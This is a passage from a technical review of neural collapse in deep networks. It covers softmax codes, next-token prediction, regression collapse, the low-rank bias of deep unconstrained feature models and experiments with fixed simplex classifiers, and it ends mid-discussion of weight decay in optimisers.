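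As τ goes to zero, the example with the smallest margin dominates the loss, so the limiting problem is to choose W and H to maximize the smallest margin. The margin of an example of class k with feature h is the smallest value of (w_k − w_j) · h over the other classes j. For fixed weights, if w_k lies outside the convex hull of the other weight vectors (the smallest convex set that contains them), the best unit feature h points from the nearest point of the hull towards w_k, and the margin equals the distance between w_k and the hull. The best W maximizes the smallest of these K distances, and Jiang and colleagues call such an arrangement a softmax code.

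Classes can lose most of their separation in two dimensions, where the K vectors form a regular polygon and each corner lies 1 − cos(2π/K) from the hull of the others. This distance is 0.19 for ten classes, compared with 1.11 for a simplex ETF in nine or more dimensions, and falls to 0.002 for a hundred classes. All the classes are still linearly separable, because no corner of a polygon lies in the hull of the others, but separating them clearly requires very long features or weights.

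*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) settles the case where K lies between d+2 and 2d. The orthoplex has 2d corners, ±e_1, …, ±e_d, where e_i is the unit vector along the i-th coordinate axis.

| Number of classes | A softmax code | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| K ≤ d+1 | Simplex ETF | K/(K−1) |
| d+2 ≤ K ≤ 2d | Any K corners of the orthoplex | 1 |
| Any K ≥ 3, with d = 2 | Regular polygon with K corners | 1 − cos(2π/K) |

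In ten dimensions, the margin is therefore 1.1 for 11 classes and exactly 1 for any number from 12 to 20.

In the orthoplex range the best arrangement is not unique. For six classes in four dimensions, two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes have a smallest margin of 1, and so does a regular tetrahedron together with a pair of opposite vectors perpendicular to it. If the features equal the weights, the average cross-entropy at temperature τ = 0.2 is 0.0211 for the triangles and 0.0203 for the tetrahedron and pair. At τ = 1 the triangles are slightly better, with 0.936 against 0.937. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* shows more generally that which softmax code has the lowest loss depends on the temperature.

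These arrangements also solve the Tammes problem of placing K points on a sphere so that the smallest pairwise distance is as large as possible. Jiang and colleagues show that, if the solutions contain no rattlers (points that can move slightly without reducing the smallest distance), NC3 holds at the optimum, meaning that features and weights coincide, exactly when softmax codes and solutions of the Tammes problem are the same. If a class's margin is larger than the smallest one, its features can also vary without changing the limiting objective, so that objective alone does not force them to coincide.

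Jiang and colleagues checked the theory on networks including a ResNet-18 with only ten feature dimensions, trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Lowering the temperature brought this network closer to the predicted geometry. Garrod and colleagues found that softmax codes can also appear in a model with several layers, even when it has enough dimensions for a simplex ETF.

### Next-token prediction

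A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. Every token in its vocabulary is a class. The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, chooses among 50,257 tokens using 768 feature dimensions. The classes are also very unequal, since some tokens appear far more often than others, and the same context can have several correct continuations.

The last point requires a change to the model. If every training example had its own feature, the model could give two occurrences of the same context different features and fit each one's next token separately. A real language model gives identical contexts the same features. The adapted model therefore has one free vector for each distinct context, and the target for each context is the distribution of tokens that follow it in the training text. Zhao, Behnia, Vakilian and Thrampoulidis analysed this version in *Implicit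 Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024).

Suppose "blue" follows a context 70% of the time and "clear" the other 30%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these frequencies, so the score of "blue" must exceed that of "clear" by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. As the penalties go to zero, this difference stays finite, but the gap between these two scores and those of all other tokens grows without limit because the other tokens never follow the context.

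A second context might have the same two continuations, but with "blue" following 40% of the time and "clear" 60%. Its features must differ from those of the first context, because "blue" must now score about 0.41 less than "clear". But this difference becomes negligible compared with the growing part of the scores, which depends only on which tokens can follow a context, not on how often each one does. The features of the two contexts therefore coincide in the limit when divided by their length. Zhao and colleagues call a related effect subspace collapse. In their result, contexts with the same set of possible next tokens coincide once their features are projected onto a suitable subspace. The full features are not expected to collapse exactly unless the frequencies also match.

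They confirmed the predictions on synthetic data and small language datasets. Their explicit results assume that the feature dimension is large, whereas ordinary language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. Many long contexts also occur only once in a training set, so the data show only one next token for each of them, even though others could have followed. Later work by Zhao and Thrampoulidis relates the features to the singular vectors of a centred matrix that records which tokens follow which contexts. This matrix plays the role that Ẑ plays for unequal classes.

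### Labels other than one-hot vectors

With squared error, the target of a class can be any vector. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) studied the effect of this choice in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, using one target vector of length K for each class. NC1 holds for every encoding.

NC3 does not always hold. If an orthogonal matrix Q rotates all the targets, replacing W with QW and b with Qb leaves both the error and the penalties unchanged. The weight vectors change but the features do not, so they no longer align. Massion and colleagues proved that with equal classes the weights and class means still match, up to scale, after a suitable rotation or reflection. They also showed that an unpenalised bias equals the average target vector, so it centres the labels.

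Whether NC2 holds depends on how similar the targets are. Suppose the targets for cats, dogs and trucks all have length 1, the cat and dog targets have a cosine of 0.6, and the truck target is perpendicular to both. With equal classes, no bias and very small penalties, the matrix of inner products of the class means is proportional to the square root of the same matrix for the targets. The class means for cats and dogs then have a cosine of 1/3, so they are less similar than their targets, and both are perpendicular to the mean for trucks. These means do not form a simplex ETF even after centring.

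Massion and colleagues describe NC2 as unproven for label smoothing with squared error, but for equal classes and no bias it follows directly from singular value thresholding. With a smoothing weight δ, the K by K matrix of targets has the eigenvalue 1 for the all-ones vector and 1 − δ for every vector whose entries sum to zero. The penalties subtract Kc from both eigenvalues. If 1 − δ exceeds Kc, the class means have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, so centring them gives a simplex ETF.

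### Regression

In regression, each example can have a different target, such as a person's age or a car's speed and steering angle, so there are no classes whose features could shrink to a point. The squared-error model instead predicts that the features lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the target has.

Let Σ_Y be the covariance matrix of the targets. With an unpenalised bias, the centred target matrix has singular values √N times the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ_Y. The penalties reduce each of them by Nλ_Z, so the best weights satisfy

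WWᵀ = √(Nλ_H/λ_W) · (Σ_Y^(1/2) − √N λ_Z I)₊,

where the plus sign means replacing negative eigenvalues with zero. Suppose speed and steering angle are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 1 in some units. With N = 10,000 and λ_Z = 0.001, the two squared weight lengths have the ratio 1.9 to 0.9. A target with a standard deviation below 0.1 would have no influence on the features at all. The rest of the features depend linearly on the targets, so two people of almost the same age have almost the same feature.

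Andriopoulos and colleagues found this pattern in real networks in 2024 and named it neural regression collapse. The last-layer features lay close to a subspace of the target's dimension, the weight vectors spanned the same subspace, and WWᵀ had the form the model predicts. They also proved that these properties hold at the optimum when the penalties are positive, but need not hold without penalties. In classification with cross-entropy, by contrast, collapse can occur without any penalty.

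Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, replaced these conditions with four that also apply to earlier layers. For a target with t numbers, they measured

- the share of the features' variance outside their t main directions, which should be close to zero,
- the similarity between features and targets, ignoring rotation and scale, which should be close to 1,
- the angles between the main directions of the features and those of the next weight matrix, which should be close to zero, and
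- the error of the best linear prediction from the features, which should be close to the error of the whole network.

Rangamani and Unal trained ResNets to estimate ages from photographs and to predict speed and steering angle in a driving simulator. They also trained eight-layer fully connected networks to imitate the control of simulated robots. The four conditions appeared together in the last few layers. They also tested targets made of several numbers that vary in fewer independent directions than there are numbers, such as four measurements of the running time of the same computation. The collapsed networks learned the smaller dimension, as the formula for WWᵀ predicts, and weight decay was necessary for the collapse.

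## What changes when the model is given more layers?

The unconstrained feature model has a single layer after its free features, so it can describe collapse in only one place. But several groups have measured partial collapse in earlier layers of trained networks as well. To study this, theorists use the deep unconstrained feature model (deep UFM), which keeps the free features but puts L fully connected layers after them. With squared error, no biases and one penalty strength λ for all the matrices, it minimises

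(1/(2N)) ‖W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W_1 H_1) …)) − Y‖² + (λ/2)(‖H_1‖² + ‖W_1‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²).

Here H_1 contains the free features, σ is ReLU, and Y is the matrix of one-hot labels. With L = 1, this is the earlier model. A linear version leaves out σ.

Deep neural collapse is neural collapse in several of the last layers at once. In each of these layers, the features of a class coincide, the class means form an orthogonal frame (or a simplex ETF after centring), and every row of the weight matrix is either zero or parallel to a class mean. This pattern is optimal in the settings covered by the early theorems, but later work showed that it usually is not when there are enough layers and classes.

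### The early results favoured collapse

Tirer and Bruna solved the case L = 2 with squared error. With linear layers, the features collapse to orthogonal frames at both levels simultaneously, unlike in real networks, where later layers are more collapsed than earlier ones. With a ReLU between the two layers, the features after the ReLU still form an orthogonal frame at the optimum, but in simulations the two levels collapse at different rates.

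The proof for ReLU assumes that applying ReLU to the optimal W_1H_1 leaves its nuclear norm unchanged. Tirer and Bruna checked this only numerically, and it held in every experiment they ran. It does not hold for all matrices. For example, the matrix of inner products of eight unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular octagon has nuclear norm 8, but replacing its negative entries with zero raises the norm to about 8.83.

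In 2023, Dang and colleagues proved that collapse remains optimal with any number of linear layers. For squared error and equal classes, the reason is a generalisation of the nuclear-norm identity. If Z is the product of L + 1 matrices, the smallest total penalty that can produce it is

((L+1)λ/2) Σ_i s_i^(2/(L+1)),

where the s_i are the singular values of Z. The squared error is smallest when Z has the same singular vectors as the label matrix, whose K singular values all equal √n. The problem then splits into K identical problems with one unknown each. Unless λ lies exactly at the threshold where zero is equally good, all K singular values have the same best value, which gives an orthogonal frame.

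Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, proved the result for ReLU layers of any depth when there are only two classes, without the assumption about nuclear norms. Deep collapse is the only optimum if

nλ^(L+1) < (L−1)^(L−1) / (2^(L+1) L^(2L)),

and all the matrices are zero if the inequality is reversed. For L = 1 this is the familiar condition Kc < 1. With a hundred examples per class, the limit on λ falls only from 0.05 at L = 1 to about 0.042 at L = 4.

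With two classes, no arrangement with a lower loss is possible. If the features of both classes were non-negative multiples of the same vector, every later layer would keep them parallel, since there are no biases, and the network could not give the two classes different labels. This argument fails only for W_1 and H_1, because the free features can be negative. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) becomes the identity after ReLU and has the same nuclear norm as the identity, so producing either one incurs the same regularization penalty. The theorem therefore does not specify the geometry of W_1 and H_1, except that the features of each class coincide.

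In the same paper, Súkeník and colleagues tested whether a real network can produce the features that the model treats as free variables. They trained a small deep UFM until it collapsed, attached its layers to a randomly initialised ResNet-20, and trained only the ResNet on CIFAR-10. Attaching the ResNet destroyed the collapse, but training restored it.

### Depth penalises rank

The following year, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, proved that the pattern does not extend to many layers and many classes. The cause is the exponent in the penalty formula. Suppose that the only ReLU in the network comes just before the last layer. Producing the input to this ReLU then takes L matrices, and the smallest penalty is

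(Lλ/2) Σ_i s_i^(2/L),

where the s_i are now the singular values of that input. The sum is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm, a family that includes the nuclear norm at exponent 1.

The earlier example compared singular values of 3 and 4 with singular values of 5 and 0. At exponent 1, the sums were 7 and 5. With L = 4 the exponent is ½, and the sums are 3.73 and 2.24. With L = 20 they are 2.26 and 1.17, and as L grows they approach 2 and 1, the numbers of non-zero singular values. The penalty on a deep stack of layers therefore depends mostly on rank. Researchers call the resulting preference for low-rank solutions a low-rank bias.

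An orthogonal frame for K classes has rank K in every layer, which makes its regularization penalty large. The output must have rank K to match the one-hot labels under squared error, but the last ReLU can raise the rank, so the solution with the lowest loss may keep the rank low until just before this ReLU. Súkeník and colleagues made this argument rigorous by constructing such a solution.

### Ten classes in five dimensions

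Each of ten classes can be assigned a different pair of five points. In the intermediate layers, the mean of each class is then a vector with five entries, one for each point, with 1 at the class's two points and 0 elsewhere. For example, the class assigned points 1 and 2 has mean (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The means of two different classes have an inner product of 1 if their pairs share a point and 0 otherwise. The ten means span only five dimensions, and ReLU does not change them because all their entries are non-negative.

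The next weight matrix feeds ten neurons, one for each pair. A neuron adds up the five numbers with a weight of −1 for its own two points and +1 for the other three. The neuron for {1, 2} therefore receives

- −2 from class {1, 2},
- 0 from a class that shares one point with it, such as {1, 3}, and
- 2 from a class that shares none, such as {3, 4}.

The ten by ten matrix of these values still has rank 5. ReLU then replaces every −2 with 0, which raises the rank to 10.

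The last layer can now reproduce the one-hot labels exactly. To score class {1, 2}, it gives a weight of 1/6 to the neuron for {1, 2} and to the three neurons whose pairs share no point with {1, 2}, and −1/12 to the other six. An example of class {1, 2} activates three neurons with weight 1/6 at a value of 2 each, so its score is 1. An example of any other class activates three neurons with weights of 1/6, −1/12 and −1/12, which add up to zero, so its score for class {1, 2} is 0.

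The construction is called the strongly regular graph solution after the graph that joins two classes when their pairs share a point. In this graph, every class has the same number of neighbours, and the number of neighbours two classes have in common depends only on whether they are joined.

The table compares the total penalties of this solution and deep collapse for ten classes, assuming that both fit the labels exactly and have the best possible scaling. Penalties are in units of λ, with one example per class. With more examples per class, both columns increase by the same factor.

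| Layers L | Deep collapse | Graph solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 20.4 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 22.6 |

With two layers, deep collapse has a lower loss than the graph solution. Súkeník and colleagues proved that the graph solution has the lower loss with L = 3 layers and K ≥ 10 classes, or with L ≥ 4 and K ≥ 6, provided every layer has at least K neurons. If K does not equal the number of pairs in some set of points, they combine the graph solution with a collapsed solution for the remaining classes, or remove surplus classes from the construction.

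The advantage grows with the number of classes K. Because r points provide r(r−1)/2 pairs, a thousand classes need only about 46 dimensions in the intermediate layers. With L layers, the ratio of the two losses falls at least as fast as a multiple of K^(−(L−3)/(2(L+1))), which is K^(−1/10) for L = 4 and K^(−1/4) for L = 7.

The solution also violates NC2 in the last layer, where Papyan and colleagues first observed it. After the final ReLU, two class means have a cosine of 1/3 if their pairs share a point and 0 otherwise, and centring the means does not produce a simplex ETF. But the theorem does not identify the true optimum, and for 6 and 15 classes, gradient descent found similar solutions with slightly lower losses.

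### Features of the same class still coincide

NC1, the collapse of each class's features to a single point, is compatible with the low-rank bias, because scatter within a class can only add dimensions. But the earlier proof of NC1 does not carry over to deeper models. It relies on each feature minimising a strictly convex function, and with ReLU layers after the feature, that function is no longer convex. Two different features could therefore in principle both be optimal for the same class.

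Súkeník and colleagues proved by contradiction that, at an optimum, all examples of a class have the same last-layer features. If two examples of a class had different features, we could build two training sets with one example per class that differ only in which of these two they include, and the same weights would be optimal for both. But the best W_L for fixed features is the solution of a penalised least-squares problem, and changing this one feature changes the solution.

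For the earlier layers, they proved only an approximate result, in which a smooth function replaces ReLU. As that function approaches ReLU, the distance between two features of the same class goes to zero. Whether NC1 holds exactly in every layer remains open, but it did in every solution their experiments found.

### What ranks does training produce?

Súkeník and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, each closer to ordinary training than the last. They first trained the model alone. They then attached a head of fully connected ReLU layers to a ResNet-20 and penalised only the head and the features entering it. Finally, they applied ordinary weight decay to every layer of the network. Deep collapse would give a rank of 10 in every row of the table.

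| Setting | Penalty | Rank of class means |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, L = 4, 50 examples per class | 0.004 | 5 to 8 |
| ResNet-20 with four-layer head on CIFAR-10, penalties as in the model | 0.005 on the head, 0.000005 on the features | 5 to 6 |
| ResNet-20 with five-layer head on CIFAR-10, ordinary weight decay | 0.08 | 8 to 9 in the third layer of the head |
| ResNet-20 with five-layer head on MNIST, ordinary weight decay | 0.04 | 5 to 7 in the third layer of the head |

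Gradient descent found the graph solution in some runs of the model, in the ResNet with model-like penalties, and on MNIST with ordinary weight decay. In the first two settings, the loss was lower than that of deep collapse, and all the intermediate layers within each run had the same rank. The features within each class coincided in every setting.

The results with ordinary weight decay are weaker evidence about typical networks because the values used, 0.08 and 0.04, are 160 and 80 times the 0.0005 that Papyan and colleagues used on most of their datasets. On CIFAR-10, the rank fell below 10 only when weight decay was high, and then only slightly. The effective ranks of the head's five layers were 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73, with the lowest in the middle layer. On MNIST, low-rank solutions were easy to reach, but deep collapse was difficult to reach.

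In experiments on the model alone, low-rank solutions outperformed collapse with fewer classes than the theorem requires. With four or more layers, gradient descent found solutions better than collapse for as few as three classes. With three layers, it found none for up to six classes and only a tiny improvement for seven. With two layers or two classes, it always found collapse, as the earlier theorems predict. Greater depth lowered the rank further. With seven layers and 15 classes, the early layers had rank 3, half the rank of the graph solution.

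### Cross-entropy does not need a final ReLU

Cross-entropy constrains the scores less than squared error does, because it only requires the correct class to have the highest score. The score matrix can then have low rank, which even linear layers can exploit. Garrod and Keating (2024) studied this case in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*.

If K is even, divide the classes into pairs. Give the correct class a score of g, its partner −g and all the others 0. The correct class leads its partner by 2g and the others by g. In the simplex solution with the same g, it leads every class by g, so the paired solution has a slightly lower cross-entropy. The simplex score matrix has K−1 singular values equal to g when n = 1, whereas the paired one has K/2 singular values equal to 2g. By the penalty formula for linear layers, the pairs are cheaper if

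(K/2) · 2^(2/(L+1)) < K − 1.

With one layer, the left side is K and the simplex is better. With two layers, the left side is about 0.79K, so the pairs are better from six classes on. With three layers, it is about 0.71K, and the pairs are better from four classes on. These are the thresholds in Garrod and Keating's theorem.

Two dimensions are enough to fit the labels of K classes. If we place K different unit vectors on a circle and use their inner products as scores, every class scores highest on its own examples, and the score matrix has rank 2. A matrix of rank 1 can do this for only two classes. Garrod and Keating proved that any fixed arrangement of higher rank has a higher penalized loss than such a rank-2 matrix once L is large enough, unless the penalty is so strong that both shrink to zero. If λ falls faster than 1/L as layers are added, at most two singular values of the best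 score matrix remain significant. The others are zero or shrink at least exponentially with L, relative to the size of the whole matrix.

The combination of loss and activation therefore determines when collapse stops being optimal.

| Loss | Layers | Proven cases in which deep collapse is not optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Linear | None, collapse is optimal at every depth |
| Squared error | ReLU | L = 3 and K ≥ 10, or L ≥ 4 and K ≥ 6 |
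| Cross-entropy | Linear | L = 2 and K ≥ 6, or L ≥ 3 and K ≥ 4 |
| Cross-entropy | ReLU | L = 4 and K > 16, or L ≥ 5 and K ≥ 10 |

With squared error and linear layers, every layer must have rank K to fit the labels, so lowering the rank can't be used to reduce the regularization penalty. Adding ReLU allows a lower rank, but only before the last ReLU, and it takes at least three layers for the resulting reduction in the penalty to exceed the increase from raising the rank again. With cross-entropy and linear layers, every layer can have low rank, so two layers are enough for a low-rank solution to outperform collapse. The larger numbers for cross-entropy with ReLU probably result from the method of proof, since Garrod and Keating compare their low-rank solution with a lower bound on the loss of collapse rather than the loss itself. They also assume that ReLU does not reduce the global mean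 of a collapsed solution relative to its simplex part, which held in their experiments.

The results in networks resembled those for squared error. A ResNet-20 with a three-layer linear head, trained with penalties like those in the model, produced a score matrix with four singular values above 10⁻⁶ on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, compared with nine for a simplex. With ordinary weight decay of 0.01, a network trained on CIFAR-10 also ended with low-rank features and scores that did not form a simplex.

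### Depth has the same effect without penalties

In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod and colleagues removed all penalties from the deep linear model with cross-entropy and found the same low-rank bias, so weight decay is not needed to produce it. Without penalties, gradient flow approaches directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of squared norms with all margins at least 1, as in the one-layer case. The simplex and the paired solution have the same smallest margin for a given g, so the comparison of their penalties still applies and gives the same thresholds. Collapse is no longer the global optimum, but it remains a local one, so gradient flow can still end there.

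The mechanism is easiest to see from the size of the scores. Under gradient flow, the norms of the L + 1 matrices become equal in relative terms as they grow, so we can scale each to norm 1. If each matrix has r equal singular values, every one of them is 1/√r. In the product, each becomes r^(−(L+1)/2), and with r of them the norm is

√r · r^(−(L+1)/2) = r^(−L/2).

Deep collapse has r = K−1. The norm of its scores relative to those of an arrangement of rank r is therefore

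((K−1)/r)^(−L/2).

With ten classes, r = 2 and L = 4, this is 4.5^(−2), or about 0.05, so for the same weight norms, the scores of the rank-2 arrangement are about 20 times as large.

Larger scores do not increase the margin by the same factor, because ten classes on a circle are close together. Relative to the norm of the scores, their smallest margin is 8% of the simplex's. Together, the larger scores and closer spacing give the circle a margin about 1.6 times that of collapse. The paired solution, which has rank 5, has a margin 2.2 times that of collapse, but the circle's margin is larger from L = 5 on.

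Garrod and colleagues proved that, as L goes to infinity, the best arrangement is a regular polygon with K corners, at least among positive semi-definite score matrices whose features have equal lengths and coincide within each class. This polygon is the softmax code for two dimensions, the best arrangement when a network has only two feature dimensions, even though this network has enough dimensions for a simplex. In their simulations, every run that ended with rank 2 produced a regular polygon. For higher ranks, networks with L = 4 had almost the same margins as one-layer models whose width equalled that rank. It is still a conjecture that all these solutions are softmax codes.

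Depth also changes the path of training. With the Hadamard starting points from the one-layer analysis, each singular value a_i of the score matrix initially grows at a rate proportional to

a_i^(2L/(L+1)).

For L = 1 the exponent is 1, so the ratio of two small singular values hardly changes at first. For L = 3 the exponent is 1.5, so the larger value grows faster in relative terms. If two values start at 0.01 and 0.005, their ratio rises from 2 to more than 5 by the time the larger reaches 0.1. The direction of collapse is therefore unstable near the origin. It becomes stable only when the sum of the rescaled singular values exceeds (K−1)(L−1)/(L+1), which is 7.5 for 16 classes and L = 3. By then, training may already have settled on a low-rank solution.

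Garrod and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 with ReLU heads of different depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With L = 1, the effective rank of the average scores was close to K−1, as collapse predicts. The rank fell as they made the head deeper, and the drop was clearer on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, a lower effective rank generally went with worse test performance, although some networks with high rank also did badly.

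### Why is collapse still common?

Ordinary training often produces collapse, which is surprising if low-rank solutions are better. Garrod and Keating proved that when λ is small, the deep linear model has collapsed critical points whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. In the one-layer model, by contrast, every critical point that is not optimal is a strict saddle. Gradient descent on the deep model can therefore stop at collapse, but their proof does not explain why it stops there more often than at other solutions.

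The width d may partly explain why training can reach collapse. Rotating the features of any layer and adjusting the next weight matrix leaves the scores unchanged. When d is large, an arrangement of rank r has about rd independent rotations in each layer, so collapse forms a larger family of solutions than any low-rank alternative. For ten classes, the dimension of this family approaches 9/5 that of the paired solution's family as d grows. In simulations with both losses, wider models collapsed more often. The argument is heuristic because the dimension of a family does not determine how many starting points lead to it.

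Garrod and colleagues give an explanation based on the initial weights. If these are random and small, and the layers are very wide, the first change in the scores is almost exactly proportional to the simplex pattern. The singular values then start to grow at nearly equal rates, so depth has little inequality to amplify, and training can reach the region where collapse is stable before they have moved far apart. The theorem covers only the first instant of training in the limit of infinite width, but the effective rank at the end of training also increased with width in their simulations and generally did so in the ResNets.

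In the deep unconstrained feature model with squared error, Súkeník and colleagues found that increasing the width made gradient descent more likely to converge to neural collapse than to low-rank solutions with lower loss. Wider models can therefore end with a higher loss.

Weaker weight decay also favours collapse. As λ goes to zero, every arrangement that fits the labels can approach zero loss, so the advantage of low rank disappears. Garrod and Keating conclude that flatness alone does not explain why training favours collapse, although some researchers expect gradient descent to tend towards flatter minima. The curvatures of the collapsed and paired solutions go to zero together, at a constant ratio. They expect a full explanation to depend on how training starts. The architecture may matter too, since most of the networks in which Papyan and colleagues found collapse have residual connections,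 which add a layer's input to its output.

### Disagreement over how to measure rank

*Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski et al., 2025) objects that studies of the deep UFM measure rank before a ReLU that can restore it, whereas the network's decisions depend on the scores. It also points out that the experiments add several layers to a standard network and use high weight decay, which may create the low rank by itself.

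The criticism of where rank is measured is only partly justified. In Súkeník and colleagues' experiments, the intermediate features were non-negative before ReLU in all layers of the head except the last, so ReLU did not change their rank. Under squared error, the scores must have rank K to fit the labels, so measuring only the scores would miss the effect. Garrod and Keating, who used cross-entropy, measured the scores and found low rank there too. The objection to the set-up is stronger, because all the network experiments attach extra fully connected layers and many use unusually high weight decay.

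Masarczyk and colleagues instead trained standard networks and varied the softmax temperature T. On CIFAR-10, the scores of a ResNet-18 had rank 9, the rank of a simplex with 10 classes, at every temperature from 1 to 1,000. On CIFAR-100, the rank was 99 at T = 1 but 57 at T = 200. A VGG-19 had rank 74 on CIFAR-100 even at T = 1. The scores of standard networks with ordinary weight decay can therefore span fewer dimensions than collapse predicts, although they attribute this to small initial scores, not to penalties on a deep head.

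Their measure counts every singular value above a small threshold, so a rank of 9 for ten classes does not mean that the nine values are equal, as a simplex requires. The effective rank that Garrod and colleagues use is sensitive to differences among the values, but it can fall below 9 even when all nine directions are present. Comparing ranks across these papers therefore requires accounting for the layer, whether the measurement comes before or after ReLU, and the threshold for counting a singular value.

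## Do full networks behave as the one-layer model predicts?

In the one-layer model, the training images do not affect the best features, every orientation of the simplex ETF is equally good, and any method that minimises the penalised loss ends at collapse. Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions in 2021, mainly on ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, and their results agreed with the model. Later experiments found that some networks train badly when the orientation is fixed in advance, and that the popular optimiser AdamW does not produce full collapse.

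### Random labels

If the images do not matter, a network should collapse even when the labels are unrelated to them. Zhu and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained ResNet-18s and four-layer fully connected networks of several widths. The widest networks learned all the random labels and collapsed. Narrower networks made more training errors and collapsed less.

This result supports treating the features as free variables, because the wide networks gave nearly equal features to images that shared only an arbitrary label. It also shows that how well the approximation holds depends on the network's size. But training error and the degree of collapse both changed with width, so the experiment does not show whether the narrow networks were unable to produce collapsed features or had just not fitted their labels. The images could also still affect how fast or how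 far a network collapses.

### Penalising the features directly

The model penalises ‖H‖², whereas ordinary training penalises the weights of the earlier layers. To compare the two, Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with penalties of 0.01 on the last layer and 0.00001 on the features, and no weight decay elsewhere. With 5,000 images per class, these values give Kc ≈ 0.22, well below 1, the threshold at which the model predicts that all features vanish.

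The collapse metrics fell in much the same way under both kinds of penalty. Test accuracy was also similar, at 77.92% with the feature penalty and 78.42% with ordinary weight decay on CIFAR-10, and 99.57% and 99.60% respectively on MNIST. This suggests that the change did not damage the networks, but the model does not predict test accuracy, so the collapse metrics are the relevant evidence. They do not depend on the overall scale of the features and weights, so the two penalties can produce the same angles even if they lead to very different feature lengths.

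### A last layer that never changes

If training always turns the last layer into a simplex ETF, we could fix that layer as a simplex ETF from the start and train only the other layers. In the model this does no harm, because the features are free variables and can align with whichever orientation we choose.

Zhu and colleagues kept the last layer fixed while training a ResNet-18 on MNIST, and a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Within-class variability and accuracy were about the same as with a trained last layer. This was also true of a ResNet-50 trained with data augmentation, which reached about 95% test accuracy. On ImageNet, fixing the last layer would remove 8% of the trainable parameters of a ResNet-50 and 53% of those of ShuffleNet, a network designed to be small.

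They also reduced the feature dimension to d = K, since the simplex ETF needs only K−1 dimensions. The networks still collapsed and their accuracy hardly changed. The smaller dimension removed 20.7% of the ResNet-18's parameters and 4.5% of the ResNet-50's. The last layer of a ResNet-18 with ten classes has only 5,120 weights, so nearly all of the removed parameters were in the layer that produces the features.

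These experiments show that a network can perform well with the predicted geometry, but not that training produces it. Before the discovery of neural collapse, researchers had trained networks with fixed last layers, some with orthonormal weight vectors, so good accuracy does not require the exact simplex.

Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, found cases in which fixing the orientation does harm. They compared a trained last layer with a fixed simplex ETF and with a third method, which moves the simplex during training. At every step, this method finds the rotation U that brings the simplex closest to the current class means, by minimising

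‖M/‖M‖ − U P/√(K−1)‖² + (δ/2)‖U − U_prev‖²,

where P = I − (1/K)11ᵀ, U has orthonormal columns, and U_prev is the previous rotation. The small second term stops the simplex from jumping between equally good rotations. In all three methods, they normalised the features and the weight vectors and used an optimiser that sets its own step sizes. The table gives the median test accuracy of five runs after 200 epochs.

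| Dataset and network | Trained last layer | Fixed simplex | Nearest simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.97% | 84.53% | 84.78% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 90.34% | 72.48% | 90.98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 51.29% | 48.03% | 50.52% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-13 | 67.54% | 62.78% | 67.14% |
| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 63.60% | 64.33% | 62.75% |
| STL-10, VGG-13 | 81.61% | 79.53% | 79.94% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.02% | 61.47% | 65.36% |

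With the fixed simplex, VGG-13 reached a median training accuracy of only 79% on CIFAR-10, and single runs ranged from 60% to 99%. Letting the simplex follow the features raised the median to 99.6%. In the one-layer model, all three methods ended at the same training accuracy with up to 1,000 classes, although the fixed and trained layers took longer as the number of classes grew. Some real networks therefore have difficulty rotating their features to a prescribed orientation, and the model cannot represent this difficulty.

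The ImageNet row mostly reflects training speed. Markou and colleagues note that in earlier work, a trained last layer with the same optimiser reached 65.5% after 350 epochs, about the same as their method reaches after 200.

*Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the test to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them with attention layers like those in language models. On Fashion-MNIST, fixing the last layer changed test accuracy from 89.80% to 90.03%. Also using fixed simplex matrices in the fully connected layers of every block cut the trainable parameters from 9.5 million to 3.2 million, with 89.78% accuracy. The method is useful for saving parameters, but the results are weak evidence about collapse because the ordinary transformer reached only 93.9% training accuracy and so never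 entered the terminal phase in which collapse normally develops.

### Two kinds of weight decay

Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and LBFGS, which estimates second derivatives. All the collapse metrics fell towards zero with each optimizer. The team concluded that collapse does not depend on the algorithm, as the landscape theorem suggests.

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, they found that the result depends on how the optimiser applies weight decay. (This Zhao is not the first author of the study of next-token prediction.)

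Write η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient of the loss without penalties. Coupled weight decay adds λW to the gradient before the optimiser processes it, which is equivalent to putting (λ/2)‖W‖² into the loss. Decoupled weight decay leaves the gradient alone and multiplies W by 1 − ηλ in a separate step. For plain gradient descent the two are identical, since

W − η(∇L + λW) = (1 − ηλ)W − η∇L.

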